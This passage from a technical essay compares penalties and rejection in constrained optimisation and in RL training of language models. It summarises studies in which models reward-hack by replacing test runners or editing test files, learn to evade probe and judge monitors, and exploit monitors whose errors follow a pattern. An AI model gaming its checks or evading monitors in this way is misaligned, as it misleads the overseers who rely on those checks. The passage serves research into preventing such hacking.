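where f_min is the lowest score of any feasible candidate and G(x) is the total violation. To add up violations in different units, the steel-frame study divides each by the largest violation of that constraint so far. If a beam is 2 tonnes too heavy and the worst so far was 10 tonnes, this adds 0.2. If it also bends 5 mm too far and the worst was 10 mm, this adds 0.5, so G is 0.7. When the weakest feasible design scores 3, the beam's fitness is 2.3, even if its own score was 20.

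Under these rules, no score can make up for a violation, but infeasible candidates can still improve. The same is true of the two-population methods for game levels, except that those methods reserve places for infeasible candidates. Runarsson and Yao's algorithm produced 200 offspring per generation and kept the best 30 as parents. Under Deb's rules, once 30 of the 200 are feasible, no infeasible candidate can become a parent, so the result is the same as outright rejection.

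Runarsson and Yao's own method, stochastic ranking, lets some infeasible candidates rank above feasible ones. It starts with the population in random order, then repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Two feasible candidates are compared by score. Any other pair is compared by score with probability P_f, and by violation otherwise. Setting P_f to 0 gives almost the same ranking as Deb's rules, and setting it to 1 ignores the constraints.

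They ran each problem 30 times at several values of P_f.

| P_f | Result on the 13 problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | worse than 0.45 on six problems and about the same on the other seven |
| 0.45 | found the best solution in every run on six problems |
| 0.475 | generally better than 0.45, but on one problem only 6 of 30 runs found anything feasible |
| Above 0.5 | feasible solutions were very hard to find, unless the best solution overall was feasible |

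Raising P_f from 0.45 to 0.475 matters because the ranking involves many comparisons, which magnify a slight bias. Suppose an infeasible candidate with a high score goes through 101 comparisons and wins whenever the score decides. It wins most of them about 16% of the time if P_f is 0.45 and about 31% of the time if P_f is 0.475.

Runarsson and Yao then replaced stochastic ranking with a penalty that rose over time and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Stochastic ranking did better on 10 of the 13 problems by every measure they used, and the two methods tied on another. On one problem, the algorithm with the rising penalty found no feasible solution in 30 runs until they made the penalty rise faster.

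They suggest that the infeasible candidates act as bridges between feasible regions. This explanation fits one of the six problems on which a P_f of 0 did worse, because its feasible region consists of many small, separate spheres. But each of these problems has one best answer and an exact formula for the violation. The results therefore concern how fast a search finds that answer, and they don't cover diversity or candidates that get past a faulty test. No single technique is clearly best, either. According to Fioravanzo and Iacca, one of the two strongest algorithms on a later set of test problems combined four constraint-handling methods.

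In a later book chapter, *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Runarsson and Yao concluded that choosing a penalty method amounts to choosing a selection scheme. So in evolution, a large enough penalty has much the same effect as rejection, because either way the candidate leaves no offspring. The two differ more in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn from a penalized attempt but not directly from a rejected one.

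### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning supplements the reward with a cost, such as the number of collisions on a robot's trip, and sets a limit on the average cost. A common method trains the robot on

reward − λ × cost

and adjusts the weight λ after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

C is the average cost in that round, d is the limit, and η sets how fast the weight changes. If the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip and the robot averages 0.3, λ rises by 0.2η. It keeps rising until the average reaches the limit. If the average falls below the limit, λ falls, and the robot can take more risks for more reward.

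The designer doesn't have to guess the weight, but the method limits only the average. A robot that makes 49 trips without a collision and has five collisions on the fiftieth averages 0.1 collisions per trip and meets the limit. This may be acceptable for a quantity such as energy use, where a good trip offsets a bad one, but not if one violation can do serious harm. If the limit is set to zero, the weight rises after every violation and never falls, but this still isn't the same as rejecting violations, because the weight rises only if the robot commits them.

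### Training a language model against a monitor

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) directly compares penalties and rejection in training a language model. The researchers built three environments, each with a loophole that lets the model earn reward without doing the task properly. A monitor checks each rollout (one complete attempt) and flags it if it seems to exploit the loophole. Training then either lowers the flagged rollout's reward or uses what the researchers call screening, which drops the rollout from the update.

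| Environment | Task | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | write programs that pass a set of tests | the program can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | give the same advice as a physician | agreeing with a patient's wrong guess earns half the reward |
| Biography | write an accurate, detailed and well-written paragraph | detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, using GRPO, with 16 answers to each of 16 prompts per step. They ran every condition ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. In the coding environment, they counted a run as a failure if exploits came to outnumber correct answers or the answers became much worse than the original model's. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard coding problems failed.

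They tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that scored how much each answer seemed to exploit the evaluation. In the basic version, a flagged program lost 3 points, as many as it could earn by passing the tests. Most runs still failed because the models learned to escape detection. Models trained against the judge ended up solving slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Models trained without the loophole did far better.

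### Random and systematic errors

To test whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by flipping a random share of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing exploits and at preserving what the model learned.

Their arithmetic for the 90% monitor helps explain this. An exploit earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 because the code compiles. A genuine attempt at the problem earned about 1.55 points on average around the time that exploits began to spread, since about 35% of these attempts succeeded. A monitor with accuracy a penalizes a share a of the exploits and, by mistake, a share 1 − a of the genuine attempts. With a penalty of 3, the average rewards are

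exploit: 3.5 − 3a
genuine attempt: 1.55 − 3(1 − a).

| Accuracy of the monitor | Average reward for an exploit | Average reward for a genuine attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |

The figures in the 90% row are the team's, and the other rows extend the same calculation. Genuine attempts pay better once the accuracy exceeds 82.5%. For a penalty of P, the threshold is

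1/2 + 1.95/(2P),

so doubling the penalty to 6 lowers it to about 66%. In principle, a large enough penalty can make up for any rate of random errors, as long as the monitor does better than chance. At 70% and a penalty of 3, exploiting still pays on average, so it says little for the real monitors that the 70% one did at least as well.

A larger penalty does not make up for errors that follow a pattern. If a monitor misses every exploit of one kind, that kind earns 3.5 points however large the penalty is. Raising the penalty lowers the reward only for exploits that the monitor catches, so the model gains more by switching to the kind that the monitor misses. When errors are random, every exploit runs the same risk, so the model has no safer kind to switch to. If this carries over to tasks, a real gate whose errors follow a pattern could do more damage than Pu and colleagues' random leaks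 did at the same rate.

A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work. Wong and colleagues tested four language models as judges. Two of them, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, classified about 86% and 85% of a test set correctly, but models trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of the problems, while those trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. The researchers think that more capable judges are harder to evade, though they want to see more judges tested.

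A second judge may not provide an independent check. In three of the runs that used Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of the other three judges on the same answers fell by 30% to 34%, although they came from different companies and played no part in the training.

### When the update drops flagged answers

GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so a single group can show how screening differs from a penalty. Suppose that 8 of 16 programs exploit the loophole, 2 solve the problem and 6 fail. Suppose also that the monitor catches 7 of the 8 exploits. Each exploit or solution earns 3.5 points, and each failure earns 0.5.

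With a penalty of 3, the seven flagged exploits drop to 0.5 points and the group's average is 1.06. Each flagged exploit is 0.56 below the average, and the missed one is 2.44 above it. These differences sum to -1.5 across the eight exploits, so on balance training discourages exploits. With screening, nine programs remain, with an average of 1.5. The missed exploit is 2 points above that average, with no other exploit to offset it, so training encourages exploits even though the monitor caught seven of the eight.

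Screening has the advantage of giving the model less information about what the monitor detects, because being caught doesn't lower its reward. Wong and colleagues tested this trade-off in the coding environment. They varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor flagged an answer, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or grew with the monitor's suspicion. For each setting, they measured the size of the penalties relative to the other rewards during the first 20 steps.

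Fewer runs failed when penalties were larger by this measure, with a correlation of −0.65. But the probe also weakened more during training when penalties were larger, though this correlation had a magnitude of only 0.24. Small penalties and monitors that rarely flagged anything did not reduce exploits. When a penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed and the model gave only wrong answers. POET's walkers had similarly learned to stop instead of risking a fall.

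Screening with the probe completely prevented the weakening. Some of these runs still failed because the model found exploits that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

Most surprisingly, 4 of 10 runs failed even when screening with the true labels removed every exploit from the update. Wong and colleagues had defined an exploit as a program that replaces the tests and does not solve the problem, so a program that replaced the tests but also solved the problem counted as correct and stayed in the update with its full reward. Training on these programs reinforced replacing the tests along with solving the problem. When the model then replaced the tests on problems it couldn't solve, screening removed those programs from the update but didn't discourage the model from writing them.

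In the other two environments, the team applied what it had learned by using easier problems, monitors that flagged more answers, screening with the probe, and a more capable judge. In medical chat, the exploit rate fell by 22 to 23 percentage points with either monitor, to that of a model trained without the loophole. For biographies, it fell by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. The probe detected only about 30% of the exploits as they spread, so screening left most of them in the update with their full reward. A penalty would have worked slightly better there.

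Easier problems helped even without a monitor. The share of unmonitored runs that failed fell from 100% to 60% when the original model's success rate on the training problems was 49% instead of 20%. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since a higher success rate raises the expected reward of genuine attempts. The team concludes that none of its methods eliminated exploits without some loss of performance. It tested only one small model, and larger ones may be better at evading a monitor.

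### Removing the bad examples first

Screening in these experiments had to deal with new exploits that the model kept producing. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which most of the models would not have found the exploit by themselves. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can cheat by editing either. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, and the researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

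When they trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Before training others, they had them imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's model o4-mini. Their filter kept every solution that passed the test, so it could not remove the roughly 1.2% that had manipulated the test by tampering with the files. After imitating these solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated on over 96% of puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning.

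One of several remedies the team tried on this model was a flat penalty p, which gave a cheating answer a reward of 1 − p, compared with 1 for a real solution and 0 for a failure. Cheating required changing a file, so a program could detect it exactly by comparing the files. With penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, cheating fell below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. Larger penalties worked better. Even with the largest, the model still earned 0.25 more for cheating on a puzzle it couldn't solve than for failing, which may explain some of the remaining cheating.

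The other successful remedy was to delete the cheating solutions before the model imitated them. The same reinforcement learning then produced almost no cheating, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the most of any condition. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also reduced cheating, but the model then solved only about 40% of the puzzles with the milder wording and none with the stricter wording.

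Khalifa and colleagues recommend deleting bad examples in advance if someone can verify the whole set once, and using a penalty otherwise. They tested both remedies on only one model, with the benefit of exact checks. Deletion was enough because this model had learned to cheat from the bad examples. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the model discovered the loophole during reinforcement learning, so there were no bad examples to delete beforehand.

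### Choosing for a generator that learns

If a monitor's errors are random, a penalty works better than screening, because the builder can make it large enough to outweigh the errors and the model learns to avoid the violation. If the errors follow a pattern, a penalty also trains the model towards whatever the monitor misses. Screening weakens that pressure but doesn't remove it, because exploits that the monitor misses still receive their full reward. Avida's organisms evolved to pass Ofria's test even though the system only rejected organisms and didn't penalize them.

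The choice also depends on whether the generator learns. A penalty has no effect on a language model that writes tasks but never trains on the results, so a builder who uses one can only reject its bad tasks. Penalizing a generator that learns may teach it to stop producing bad candidates, which saves computing time. If 90% of its proposals are invalid and rejection doesn't change this, each usable task takes ten attempts on average.

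Both studies filtered a solver's answers, but a system that generates its own tasks also has a proposer. Its builder can decide separately whether the solver may train on a task and whether the proposer loses reward for writing it. Absolute Zero kept invalid programs out of the solver's training and also penalized the proposer for them. A rule against harmful tasks needs a filter to keep them out of training, with or without a penalty. A penalty might make harmful proposals rarer, or it might teach the proposer to write harmful tasks that the filter misses. Wong and colleagues' results make the second outcome plausible, but neither study tested a proposer.
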